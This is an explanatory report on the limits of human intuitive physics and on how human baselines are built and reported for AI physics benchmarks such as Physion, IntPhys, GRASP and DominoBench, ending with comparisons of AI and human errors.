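Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose between two ways of reasoning, depending on how much precision they need. A small error in placing the bucket can mean missing the ball, so people have reason to simulate its path. A request to draw the path may sound like a request for the general direction. A student can reason that the ball is moving right and gravity pulls it down, and draw a slanting line. Students earned a point for each successful catch or release, but nobody scored their drawings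 in front of them. An experiment could test this explanation by asking for more precise drawings, but the pendulum experiments did not ask for them.

A simpler possibility is that people use the same simulation for every task but report its results less carefully when they draw. A few rough points from a parabola can look like a straight line. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because people make similar mistakes when they describe motion in words without first drawing it. The explanation would hold only if those descriptions were also careless reports of an accurate simulation.

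Fischer and Mahon (2022) argue that the brain makes physical predictions from a first-person perspective, to guide action, and that errors arise when a problem requires an outside view of an abstract scene. Vicovaro objects that people often judge animations seen from outside quite well, and that they still make errors in realistic first-person tasks. Researchers also disagree about what counts as action. For some, it means moving a real object, but the students in the pendulum study only moved a mouse.

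Kozhevnikov and Hegarty, by contrast, argue that people's immediate responses follow impetus beliefs, and that people who know the correct physics can correct those responses when they reflect. Smith and colleagues reply that the evidence for errors in immediate responses comes largely from tests of people's memory of where a moving object vanished, and that the errors in those tests may reflect a perceptual bias.

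### How far the pendulum results reach

The students in the pendulum experiments were all undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. The main earlier evidence comes from the same researchers, who reported a similar pattern with 57 participants in *Consistent Physics Underlying Ballistic Motion Prediction* (2013). They changed their explanation of the catching errors from people underestimating the ball's speed in the 2013 model to people being unsure of the pendulum's distance in the 2018 model. Newton's equations fitted well both times, but the source of the uncertainty is less settled.

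The students always drew last. If practice with the pendulum had any effect, it should have improved their drawings, but tiredness or boredom after 480 trials could have made them worse. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because participants in the second experiment had not done the other tasks and still drew mostly wrong paths. However, only the first experiment compared the same person's actions and drawings.

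### No single score for projectile motion

Human accuracy on projectile motion has no single value, even for one group in one study. Of the 32 students given the pendulum problem, 6 percent drew every path correctly and 22 percent drew roughly physical paths. The calibrated model was the best fit for 75 percent of the students, but this figure does not measure accuracy, because those students made systematic errors in placing the bucket and timing the release.

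A human baseline for an AI system should come from people who did the same task. The catching results are the closer comparison for a system that has to predict where a moving ball will land, and the diagram results are closer for one that has to choose among paths on a still diagram. A system could outscore the students who picked a printed path for the curved tube, yet do worse than those who reached out and caught the ball.

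## How do the errors vary with age, schooling and the individual?

Physical judgments don't always improve with age. Preschoolers do better than older children on the curved-tube problem, and many 2-year-olds look for a ball in a place it could reach only by passing through a solid shelf, although young infants seem surprised by such an outcome. Physics courses correct fewer errors than one might expect. Adults given the same questions and instructions still differ in their answers.

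### From boxes to balance scales

Infants' expectations about support change in steps. Renée Baillargeon and her co-workers traced these steps by showing infants boxes in various positions on a platform and measuring how long they looked.

| Age | What infants expect a box to need in order to stay up |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 months | Any contact with the platform |
| About 5 months | Contact with the top of the platform, not just its side |
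| About 6½ months | More than half of its bottom surface on the platform |
| About 8 months | Less than half is enough if the middle of the box is supported |
| About 12½ months | If the box is lopsided, more of the box on the platform than off it |

In one of these experiments, as Margoni and colleagues describe it, 4½-month-olds watched a gloved hand release a box either on the platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed still in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it hung in the air. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

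By about 13 months, infants' expectations match mechanics for the boxes in these experiments, but the last rule in the table is still not the centre-of-mass rule. Suppose 60 percent of an object's mass is in a block 10 centimetres long, which rests on the platform with one end at the edge. The other 40 percent is in an arm that sticks out 40 centimetres past the edge. More of the object is on the platform than off it. But the block's centre is 5 centimetres inside the edge and the arm's is 20 centimetres outside, so the combined centre of mass is

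0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 20 = 5 centimetres

outside the edge, and the object falls. Someone who wants to get this right has to consider how far out each part is as well as how heavy it is.

Children solve problems that require this at a much later age. In a 1974 experiment, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked children to balance beams across a narrow support, including some with extra weight at one end. The youngest often succeeded by feel, sliding the beam until it stopped tipping. Somewhat older children insisted on placing the midpoint of every beam on the support, and some said the unevenly weighted beams could not be balanced. Children generally learn to allow for the uneven weight at about 7 or 8.

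Balance-scale problems are harder still. The child sees weights on pegs at different distances from the pivot and predicts which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights by their distance from the pivot. Three weights on the second peg give 3 × 2 = 6 and two weights on the fourth give 2 × 4 = 8, so the side with fewer weights goes down. In Siegler's 1976 study, 5-year-olds mostly just compared the number of weights. Adolescents also considered distance, but few of them multiplied.

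These tasks make different demands, so it would be misleading to describe the results as one ability that takes more than ten years to mature. The infant looks at a scene in which the outcome is already visible. The child with the beam has to balance it but can feel each attempt fail, and the child with the scale has to predict a result by combining two quantities.

### Worse at school age

In a 1986 study, Kaiser and colleagues gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but school-aged children were more likely to draw a wrong path. Accuracy plotted against age is therefore U-shaped.

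A second study gave evidence against the possibility that the youngest children drew straight lines just because they find curves hard to draw, or because they answer every such question that way. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that school-aged children are developing theories of motion that include some false principles. They compare this with "growth errors" in other areas, in which children get worse at something because they have started to apply a rule. For example, a child who used to say "went" may start saying "goed". The children who tried to balance every beam at its midpoint seem to have made a similar error.

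A preschooler with no ideas about curved motion might draw the correct path simply by continuing the line in the direction the ball was last heading, without knowing that objects move in straight lines when no force acts. Matching college students on this problem is also not very hard, since many of them get it wrong.

The U shape does not appear in every problem about motion. On the problem of a ball rolling off a table, older children did better than the youngest ones. Both problems test the principle that an object keeps its velocity unless a force changes it, but a 5-year-old would score higher than a 9-year-old on a test with only tube problems and lower on a test with only table problems.

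### Looking and searching

At 2½ months, infants already react to a ball that seems to have gone through a wall. In an experiment that Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the experimenters lifted the screen, infants looked longer if the ball was on the far side of the wall than if it was resting against the near side. Four-month-olds also looked longer when an object dropped behind a screen and turned up below a solid shelf.

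In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) turned the shelf version into a search task. Two-year-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen three times and each time saw it lying on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another directly below, put the screen back and dropped the ball again. The ball could only be in the upper cup, but most children reached for the lower one.

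| Group | Number of children | Reached for the upper cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age 2, saw the ball land on the floor before the shelf was there | 30 | 40% |
| Age 2, saw the ball land on the shelf from the start | 30 | 80% |
| Age 2, saw no ball fall | 30 | 83% |
| Age 2½, saw the ball land on the floor before the shelf was there | 15 | 93% |

The last group of 2-year-olds could not have known where the ball was, so their 83 percent shows how strongly children preferred the upper cup, probably because it was easier to reach. Most children in the first group overcame this preference and searched where they had seen the ball before. But that habit can't be the whole explanation, because in a later experiment without the earlier drops, 2-year-olds chose correctly on 45 percent of trials, about chance, and did not improve over four trials even though they saw the right answer each time.

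Older toddlers fail a harder version. Keen and Shutts (2007), in *Object and event representation in toddlers*, review experiments in which a ball rolls behind a screen with four doors and stops at a barrier, whose top sticks up above the screen. Children have to open the door next to the barrier, and they do not manage this reliably until about age 3. The researchers tried to find out what was stopping them:

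- In one experiment, the children saw the ball stop at the barrier before the screen came down. Only 2 of 18 2-year-olds then did better than chance.
- Eye-tracking showed that 2-year-olds looked at the barrier on only a fifth of trials. When they did look at it, they still opened the right door just 25 percent of the time, which is the chance rate with four doors.
- The researchers wrapped the barrier in flashing red lights and used a wooden ball that hit it with a clunk. This and other attempts to draw attention to the barrier raised scores by only a few percentage points.

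The gap between looking and searching also appears within the same children. In a 2003 experiment that Keen and Shutts discuss, 2½-year-olds looked longer when an opened door revealed the ball on the wrong side of the barrier, but failed when they had to find the ball themselves. Infants show a similar gap in simpler hiding games. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, 8-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong place, yet 9-month-olds often search in the first hiding place after watching someone hide the object in a second one.

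Toddlers can predict a path that they reject when they see it. Hood and colleagues cite a study in which 2-year-olds said an object falling straight down off a cliff "looks silly" compared with one following the correct curve. But when asked beforehand where the object would land, the children chose the spot straight below the edge.

### What looking time shows

Hood and colleagues suggest that searching is harder because a toddler choosing a cup has to predict the outcome. Infants in a looking experiment see the outcome and need only notice that something doesn't fit, so on this view they may not be predicting anything.

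A 2006 experiment reviewed by Keen and Shutts tested this with 2-year-olds and the four-door screen. A puppet opened either the correct door, next to the barrier, or a wrong one, and found no ball behind it. The toddlers looked longer at the empty space behind the correct door, so they seem to have expected the ball there before the screen rose. When it did rise, they looked equally long whether the ball was in a possible or an impossible place. Infant studies normally rely on this second measure, so the evidence is mixed. Keen and Shutts suggest that the toddlers had already reacted to the empty door, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, 2-year-olds have some expectation about where the ball is but can't use it to choose a door.

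Another experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe is less open to the objection that infants may just be responding to what looks new. A tall toy rabbit moved behind a screen with a window in its upper half but did not appear in the window. Infants of 5½ months looked longer at this than at the same event with a short rabbit, which would not have reached the window. Other infants were first shown two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and also two short ones. These infants looked equally at the two events, presumably because two tall rabbits, one on each side of the window, would explain why no rabbit appeared in it. Both groups watched the same test events, so a simple preference for one display would not account for the difference.

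The effect is small, however. Kunin and colleagues put it at 0.29 standard deviations in the studies they pooled, or between 0.17 and 0.23 after two corrections for possible publication bias. If looking times followed two bell curves 0.29 standard deviations apart, a random look at an unexpected event would be longer than a random look at an expected one about 58 percent of the time. Studies of older infants found smaller effects than studies of younger ones. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of how much an infant understands, even if its existence shows that infants have some expectations.

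Other measures give less favourable results. In *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, the pupils of 18-month-olds widened in response to violations involving hidden objects, while those of 10-month-olds gave no evidence of such expectations. Because the method detected surprise in the older group, the negative result in the younger group is some evidence that they lacked these expectations. However, looking time may detect expectations that are too weak to affect pupil size.

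Even the researchers who credit infants with the most knowledge report that infants make systematic errors. According to Baillargeon, infants at 2½ months expect any object behind a screen to be hidden, whatever the object's height and even if the screen has an opening. By 5½ months, as the rabbit experiment shows, they take both the height and the opening into account.

### What physics courses change

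Physics teachers measure intuitive mechanics with the *Force Concept Inventory*, a multiple-choice test that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published in 1992. It needs no calculation. Each question offers one answer that fits Newton's mechanics and four wrong ones, many based on misconceptions that students had expressed in earlier research. In one question, a heavy truck collides with a small car. The two push on each other equally hard, but many students answer that the truck pushes harder. Other questions involve a ball leaving a curved channel, a ball whose string breaks and an object falling from an aeroplane.

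Random guessing would give a score of about 20 percent. Someone who firmly believed the common misconceptions could score lower, because the wrong answers are meant to be tempting.

In 1998 Hake compared results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who took either the inventory or a similar earlier test before and after the course. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

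*g* = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

The average was 0.23 in traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in courses with more discussion and hands-on work. A class that started at 45 percent would thus finish at about 58 percent after typical lectures and 71 percent after the more active kind of course. Even in the better courses, about half of the initial errors remained. (The courses were not randomly assigned, and teachers who were pleased with their results may have been readier to send them in.)

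Shtulman argues in *Conceptual and Epistemic Obstacles to Understanding Science* that scientific theories coexist with intuitive ones and never fully replace them. Adults with extensive science education can usually tell scientific claims from unscientific ones, but they are slower when the science contradicts intuition. An expert who answers correctly given unlimited time could therefore make more errors under time pressure. The physics teachers in Dye's study made a different kind of error by applying the rule for balls to people running out of a spiral.

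### Differences between people

Averages can hide large differences even among people without special training. Bahr and colleagues made this point about research on stability and analysed each person's judgments of the two-cube stacks separately. Some people accepted a much larger range of positions than others. The researchers excluded 10 of their 43 participants for poor data quality, so a human score from an online experiment like this depends partly on who is excluded.

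In Samuel and Kerzel's study, explaining the rule for balance helped most among people who had been most biased towards "it will fall". Some of that pattern could be chance, because people with an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next. In Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco's study of tilted objects, children were even more inclined than adults to predict a fall. The researchers suggest that children locate an object's centre less precisely.

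Even infants vary greatly in how long they look at impossible events, according to *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events*, which also cites evidence that an infant's interest in such events is fairly stable. An infant who looks only briefly may therefore be less curious rather than less knowledgeable.

The experiments on tubes, towers and collisions provide little evidence about older adults or different cultures. Most of the adults were university students. The two-cube experiment included people aged 19 to 66, but it had only 33 participants, and the researchers did not analyse the results by age. Many infant studies don't report participants' backgrounds, and Kunin and colleagues think the samples were probably mostly White children from North America and Western Europe.

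In a 2003 study by Peng and Knowles, Americans and Chinese people without formal physics education explained eight physical events. The Americans referred more to properties of the object, such as its weight, and less to its surroundings, such as the water it was in, than the Chinese participants did. But people who explain an event differently may still predict the same outcome, so it would be risky to assume either that the errors are universal or that they are specific to Western students.

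### Three fields with three verdicts

Researchers in education, developmental psychology and cognitive psychology have reached conflicting conclusions about how good people's untaught physics is, as ECR Hub's *How Many Intuitive Physics Systems are There* points out. Roughly, the verdicts correspond to the fields like this:

| Field | Typical task | Verdict on untaught intuitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
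| Physics education | Choose among written answers that include common mistakes | Largely wrong |
| Developmental psychology | React to a possible or an impossible event | Wrong at first in infancy, but largely right before much schooling |
| Cognitive psychology | Predict the outcome of a visible scene | Largely right |

Education researchers, developmental psychologists and cognitive psychologists have mostly worked separately. Hartshorne and Jing (2025) note that education researchers still focus on people's mistakes and treat finding and replacing wrong ideas as the main task of teaching. Education tests therefore leave out easy everyday cases, because a teacher has little use for a question that every student gets right. Developmental psychologists need events that a baby can react to, so they choose violations of physics that any adult would notice, such as a ball passing through a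 wall. Cognitive psychologists often generate scenes by computer and ask how closely people's predictions follow a physical model. A person can do well by that standard while still making errors.

So all three verdicts could be true of the same adult. The students in the pendulum experiments came close to showing this, as their drawings were mostly wrong but their catches were fairly accurate. A factor analysis reported in 2025 examined which answers to a large set of mechanics questions tend to occur together. Its results support the idea that people use several mechanisms, to different extents in different tasks. If so, adults have no overall level of competence for the three fields to disagree about.

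### "Infant-level" and "adult-level"

A claim that an AI system has "infant-level" physics needs to specify an age, a physical principle and a kind of response. At 2½ months, infants look longer when a ball seems to have passed through a wall, but they also wrongly expect a tall object to stay hidden behind a screen with a window in it. A system that shows more surprise when the ball seems to pass through the wall has matched the average reaction of a group of infants to one principle. That match doesn't show that the system could say where the ball is, which 2-year-olds often can't do either.

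Infant studies report a difference in average looking time, not the share of questions that infants got right. If an AI system is correct on 90 percent of video pairs in a test inspired by this research, there may be no infant score to compare with that result.

"Adult-level" is also imprecise unless we know which adults took the test, what they had learned and what they had to do. Physics students before a course, the same students afterwards and their teachers would set three different standards on the Force Concept Inventory. One correct answer also cannot place a system on a scale from child to adult, because many 4-year-olds draw the same straight path as a physicist for the ball leaving the tube.

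## What human scores do AI physics tests report?

Published human scores on AI physics tests range from about 71 to 96 percent, on questions where guessing would score about 50 percent. Part of the spread comes from the physics being tested, since adults hardly need to think about whether a ball can vanish but often misjudge where it will end up. The scores also depend on how carefully people watched and on whether researchers scored each person's answers or a group's vote.

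Participants in Physion predicted whether two objects would touch, and annotators for IntPhys 2 judged whether events were possible. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original IntPhys, in which objects vanish or appear, change shape, or jump from one place to another. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) simulated 16 experiments from developmental psychology, with violations of principles such as gravity, support and inertia. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) added a test about chain reactions in still pictures. It has no human score because Ferrara took the answers from a physics simulator instead of testing people.

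| Test | Question | Who answered | Scoring | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physion | Will these two objects touch? | 800 people recruited through Prolific, about 100 per video | Average of individuals | 74.2% |
| IntPhys | How plausible is this video, from 1 to 6? | 540 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two per video | Average of individuals | about 71% |
| IntPhys 2 | How plausible is this video, from 1 to 4? | Annotators supplied by Moravia, three per video | Majority of three | 96.4% (main set), 92.4% (held-out set) |
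| GRASP | Is this event plausible? | 120 people on Mechanical Turk, three per video | Majority of three | about 80% |
| DominoBench | Who dies if someone pushes the ball? | Nobody | – | – |

(The IntPhys score is an average over the error rates for its different kinds of video. The GRASP score covers 640 of the test's 4,096 videos.)

Reported human scores can differ even for a single test. The text of *Physion* gives 71 percent, but the scores it lists for its eight types of scene average 75 percent. Li and colleagues calculated 74.2 percent from the individual responses. The scores may differ partly because they include different participants. The *Physion* researchers excluded 112 of their 800 participants for failing attention checks. At 150 answers per person, that would leave about 103,000 answers. Li and colleagues count 120,450, about as many as all 800 people would have given, so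 their figure probably includes participants who had been excluded.

*Physion++*, a 2023 sequel by Tung, Ding and colleagues, makes the contact question depend on properties that a single frame doesn't reveal, such as mass, friction and bounciness. Each video first shows the objects interacting so viewers can work out these properties. In some scenes, a curtain then hides the objects while they move to new positions. The test videos come in pairs that look identical at the start of the prediction phase but end differently. Someone who judged only from that starting view would give the same answer to both and score exactly 50 percent. People did much better than every model the researchers tested.

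### Impossible events and uncertain outcomes

Predicting an outcome usually requires rough estimates of quantities. Whether a rolling ball reaches a block, for example, depends on its speed, the slope and the friction, and a small error in judging any of these can change the answer. Participants in Physion were right 88 percent of the time about rolling and sliding objects but only 64 percent of the time about objects attached to one another. On some videos they did significantly worse than chance. Many of these videos had a badly obstructed view, or an outcome that a slightly different starting arrangement would have reversed. Under these conditions, uncertainty about positions can lead most people to the same wrong answer, as it does with delicately balanced towers.

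People can spot an impossible event without such precision, which helps explain their high score on IntPhys 2. But the original IntPhys also used impossible events, and people scored about 25 points lower on it.

Inattention probably accounts for some of that gap. Each IntPhys participant rated 40 videos in about seven minutes for a dollar. The researchers told them that some videos showed impossible events, but not what kind. Even in the easiest condition, where a stationary object appeared or vanished in plain view, participants misjudged 12 percent of the videos. If they were always right when watching and guessed otherwise, they guessed on about 24 percent of those videos.

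Bordes and colleagues made the task easier for people in IntPhys 2. They thought the artificial walls hiding objects in the original had lowered human scores, so they used more natural ways of hiding things, such as a camera that moves away and comes back. Each annotator also saw all four videos of a scene, two possible and two impossible, and could compare them when unsure about one.

Voting raises the score further. If each of three people has a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

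*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*).

| Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of a majority of three |
| --- | --- |
| 71% | 80% |
| 74% | 83% |
| 88.6% | 96.4% |

On this calculation, the 71 percent scored by individuals on IntPhys and the 80 percent scored by voting on GRASP could come from equally accurate people. The 96 percent on IntPhys 2 could come from annotators who were each wrong on one video in nine. In practice, voting usually raises accuracy by less than this, because people tend to find the same videos difficult.

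### Violations that people miss

The IntPhys results show most clearly which impossible events people miss. Riochet and colleagues compared violations in plain view with violations behind a screen. The table shows how often people misjudged the videos, including possible videos that they rated as implausible.

| What the object did in the impossible videos | Errors, in plain view | Errors, behind a screen |
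| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeared or vanished | 18% | 30% |
| Changed shape | 22% | 30% |
| Jumped to another place | 28% | 47% |

People scored close to chance when an object jumped while hidden. (The paper's text describes the visible jumps as the ones close to chance, but its figures show that it was the hidden ones.) To notice a hidden jump, a viewer has to predict when and where a moving object should come out from behind the screen. A test of "impossible events" can therefore include questions that require predicting an exact outcome, which people find hard.

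Riochet and colleagues suggest that people used shortcuts when they couldn't see the violation. For example, they may have checked only that the video ended with as many objects as it started with, which would miss an object that vanished and came back. The researchers attribute the errors to limited attention, although the videos contained at most three objects, fewer than people can usually track.

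In GRASP, people failed to notice that a ball bounced off at the wrong angle. Someone who accepts every bounce as plausible gets all the possible videos right and all the impossible ones wrong. If there are equal numbers of each, that person scores 50 percent, the same as the average score from guessing. A score near chance can therefore come from making the same error every time, and readers need separate scores for possible and impossible videos to distinguish this from guessing.

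The annotators for IntPhys 2 were wrong much less often. Their majority vote was wrong on 36 of the 1,012 videos in the main set and 26 of the 344 in the held-out set, which has moving cameras, realistic objects and complex backgrounds. They were least accurate, at 90 percent, when judging whether an object kept its shape and appearance while the camera moved. They scored 97 percent on the same task when the camera was fixed.

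### Dropping the questions people get wrong

Test designers sometimes remove questions on which human answers disagree with the answer key. This can be sensible if the video is faulty or the question is ambiguous, but it also removes questions that people get wrong because they misunderstand the physics.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, each person has a 90 percent chance of being right. On the other 20, most people share a mistaken belief, and each person has only a 30 percent chance of being right. The designers then drop those 20 questions.

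| | All 100 questions | The remaining 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 78% | 90% |
| Majority vote of a large panel | 80% | 100% |
| System that is always right | 100% | 100% |
| System that copies the majority | 80% | 100% |

Removing the questions that the human vote got wrong makes the vote look perfect. It also removes the only questions on which a system that knows the physics would answer differently from one that has learned people's mistakes, so the test can no longer distinguish them.

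If the designers use the same answers to choose the questions and to compute the human score, filtering inflates the baseline even when people's errors are random. Suppose everyone has an 80 percent chance of being right on every question, three people answer each one, and the designers keep the questions that at least two of them got right. The three people will average about 86 percent on the remaining questions, although a new panel would still average 80. Using one group to choose the questions and another to set the baseline avoids this problem, but it does not restore the questions that were removed because people made the same mistake.

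The tests in the table handled difficult questions differently:

- The designers of Physion deliberately kept some videos that are hard or even impossible to predict from what is visible. They wanted to know whether models make human-like errors, and a model that got these videos right might be using some unintended shortcut.
- Riochet and colleagues scored people on all 10,800 videos in the IntPhys test set, including the types that people found hardest.
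- Jassim and colleagues kept the bouncing test in GRASP but marked it so that other researchers can leave it out. If people scored 50 percent on that test, leaving it out would raise the average over the 16 tests from 80 to 82 percent.
- Bordes and colleagues checked the tasks in IntPhys 2 for clear violations and for agreement with human judgments. They wanted a test that was hard for models but easy for people.

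The human score of 96 percent on IntPhys 2 is therefore partly a result of the test's design. It shows that careful viewers can recognise the violations chosen for the test, but it can't be used to estimate how often people notice physical violations in general.

Ferrara also discarded questions from DominoBench. He removed 73 of 500 pairs because the simulator counted a person as hit although the moving object did not touch the drawn figure. He did not use human answers to decide what to remove, so any questions that would mislead people are still in the test.

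### When people supply the answer key

In all these tests, a simulator or the designers' script determines the correct answer, so people's answers can be wrong. Because AI-generated videos have no such answer key, researchers often ask people whether a video looks physically plausible and treat their judgment as the correct answer. Human accuracy is then 100 percent by definition, and any violation the raters miss counts as correct physics.

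Human plausibility ratings can favor a video generator that violates physics more often. Suppose two generators each make 100 clips. In 20 of the first generator's clips, an object visibly disappears, and the raters catch every case. In 50 of the second generator's clips, a ball bounces at the wrong angle, and the raters catch one case in ten. If the raters make no other errors, they will call 80 of the first generator's clips plausible and 95 of the second's, although the second produced more than twice as many violations. A developer who trained a generator to get higher ratings from these raters would have little reason to fix the bounces.

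Raters are likely to miss errors in how objects fall, as well as hidden jumps and wrong bounces. In the earlier experiments, many viewers saw a straight fall where an object had curved forward, and people accepted impossibly fast falls for a wooden sphere. In such cases, raters might even mark correct motion as wrong because it looks unnatural to them.

Human ratings measure whether a video looks right to people, which may be all a film-maker needs. Riochet and colleagues suggest using human answers as a second reference alongside the physical ground truth, especially for systems meant to model human perception.

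Real footage lets researchers check generated video without relying on human judgment. *Physics-IQ*, which Bordes and colleagues cite, uses real videos to test understanding of fluids, solids, optics, magnetism and heat. If a generator continues a clip from its opening frames, researchers can compare the result with the rest of the real video. This comparison can reveal that a ball bounces at the wrong angle even if a viewer wouldn't notice.

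But footage shows only one of the ways an event could have gone. If a filmed die lands on two and the generated one lands on four, the generator has not necessarily broken any physical law. Footage is therefore a better standard for judging a generated video of a ball rolling down a ramp than one of a glass shattering on the floor. Riochet and colleagues raise this problem for prediction tests in general, and add that comparing pixels can penalise a model that puts every object in the right place but gets the colours or textures wrong.

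### Where AI systems stand at the end of 2026

On Physion, the best video model in a September 2026 comparison has almost caught up with people. Li and colleagues took V-JEPA 2, Meta's video prediction model, and trained a small additional network on about 8,000 labelled scenes to answer the contact question. Over eight training runs it averaged 73.2 percent. Two other vision models, VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, reached 68 and 67 percent. V-JEPA 2 trails the human score of 74.2 percent by a single point, but it would be ahead of the 71 percent in the original paper's text. Whether it has reached "human level" thus depends on which version of the human score one uses. (It also gets different videos wrong than people do.)

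By 2025, models had overtaken the human participants on the original IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs. When it judged single videos, as the participants had, it did at least as well as they did on all three kinds of violation. The participants set a low standard, however, because they often misjudged videos in which an object vanished in plain view.

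The best-known results on IntPhys 2 and GRASP date from 2025 and are a poor guide to current systems. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 scored 58 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model since succeeded by Gemini 4, scored 56 percent. On GRASP, V-JEPA chose correctly in 66 percent of pairs. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) found that no vision-language model they tried exceeded 54 percent on GRASP overall, although one got 98 percent on a test of support. In some cases, the part of the model that processes images had distinguished possible from impossible videos, but the part that produces text did not use that information.

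The human score to compare with newer IntPhys 2 results is 92.4 percent rather than 96.4, because Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* scores submissions only on the held-out set, whose answers are not public.

DominoBench provides the most recent evidence about general-purpose models. Each picture shows a ball about to set off a chain of mechanisms such as ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, with people standing or lying in the way. The model has to predict who dies. The pictures come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which determines whether one person survives. In one pair, a seesaw tips if its counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide but not if it is 1.5.

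Ferrara tested 30 models. The table shows four of the models that answered all 854 questions, and the score a model would get by giving the same answer to both pictures in every pair.

| Model | Right about the deciding person | Everything right in both pictures | Right about the deciding person, with the calculation supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75% | 39% | 80% |
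| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 16% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59% | 13% | 88% |
| Same answer to both pictures | 50% | 0% | 50% |

On a smaller set of 124 questions, Gemini 4 Argon was right about the deciding person 71 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 69 percent. Seeing the picture accurately doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Three Claude models improved by no more than 6 points when given exact coordinates as text instead of a picture. They improved much more when Ferrara wrote out the calculation that decides the outcome and the numbers it needs. Some of those numbers, such as the speed of a ball on arrival, are not visible in a still picture, so the models had lacked information as well as a method.

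These scores show that current models often fail to match the simulator when a small difference decides the outcome, but not that they do worse than people. Physion's participants judged about 69 percent of its domino scenes correctly, but they first watched a second and a half of motion, and the scenes weren't deliberately paired to be nearly identical. A person glancing at a DominoBench picture might well miss a quarter of a square on a counterweight, but could work out the torque with a calculator and half an hour.

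## Do AI systems make the same mistakes as people?

Two respondents can get the same score on a test while getting different questions wrong. Researchers who compare people and AI systems question by question have mostly found that the two make different mistakes. But some AI models share people's tendency to expect tall or crooked stacks to fall, and an early version of ChatGPT repeated some of the misconceptions of physics students.

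### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 80 right. Their answers compare like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 68 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 12 | 8 |

*Item-level agreement* is the share of questions to which two respondents give the same answer. If both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they must have given the same answer, so agreement here is the 68 percent of questions both got right plus the 8 percent both got wrong, or 76 percent.

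That sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree on half the questions. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the person and the machine each answer "yes" to half the questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 and kappa is (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52.

Part of that agreement exists only because both are good at the test. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called *error consistency*, which uses this higher figure as the expected agreement in the kappa formula. In the example, error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

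*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple interpretation of error consistency for two equally accurate respondents. For example, we would expect a value of 0.25 if the machine copied the person on a quarter of the questions and answered the rest independently.

Error consistency is harder to interpret when one respondent is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 75 percent of the questions right, a machine gets 95 percent right, and the person misses every question the machine misses. They agree on 80 percent of the questions, but they would be expected to agree on 72.5 percent by chance, so error consistency is only 0.27. A machine that is always right has an error consistency of zero with anyone who makes mistakes. Low values therefore become less informative as AI systems improve. Klein and colleagues recommend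 using questions that people get right about half the time, which removes the problem.

A high value doesn't prove that two respondents reason alike, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps. The estimates are also noisy. Even with 400 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed well-known results on object recognition, the difference between people and machines held up, but many differences between models did not.

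### Equal scores, different errors

V-JEPA 2 scores only a point below people on Physion's contact question (73.2 against 74.2 percent). But when Li and colleagues compared the majority answer from its eight training runs with the majority answer from about 100 people on each of the 1,200 videos, the two answers differed on 26.4 percent of the videos (kappa = 0.48). The other two models, VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, differed from people on about 30 percent (kappa = 0.40).

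The models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled people's. On average, two models both got wrong 41 percent of the videos that at least one of them got wrong. For a model and the human majority, the overlap was 26 percent.

V-JEPA 2's overall score is close to the human one because large differences between types of scene cancel out.

| Type of scene | V-JEPA 2 | People | Difference (points) |
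| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects attached to each other | 75.6% | 63.8% | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8% | 76.0% | +4.8 |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 80.3% | +3.5 |
| Dropped objects | 69.7% | 74.0% | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 67.7% | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% | −11.8 |

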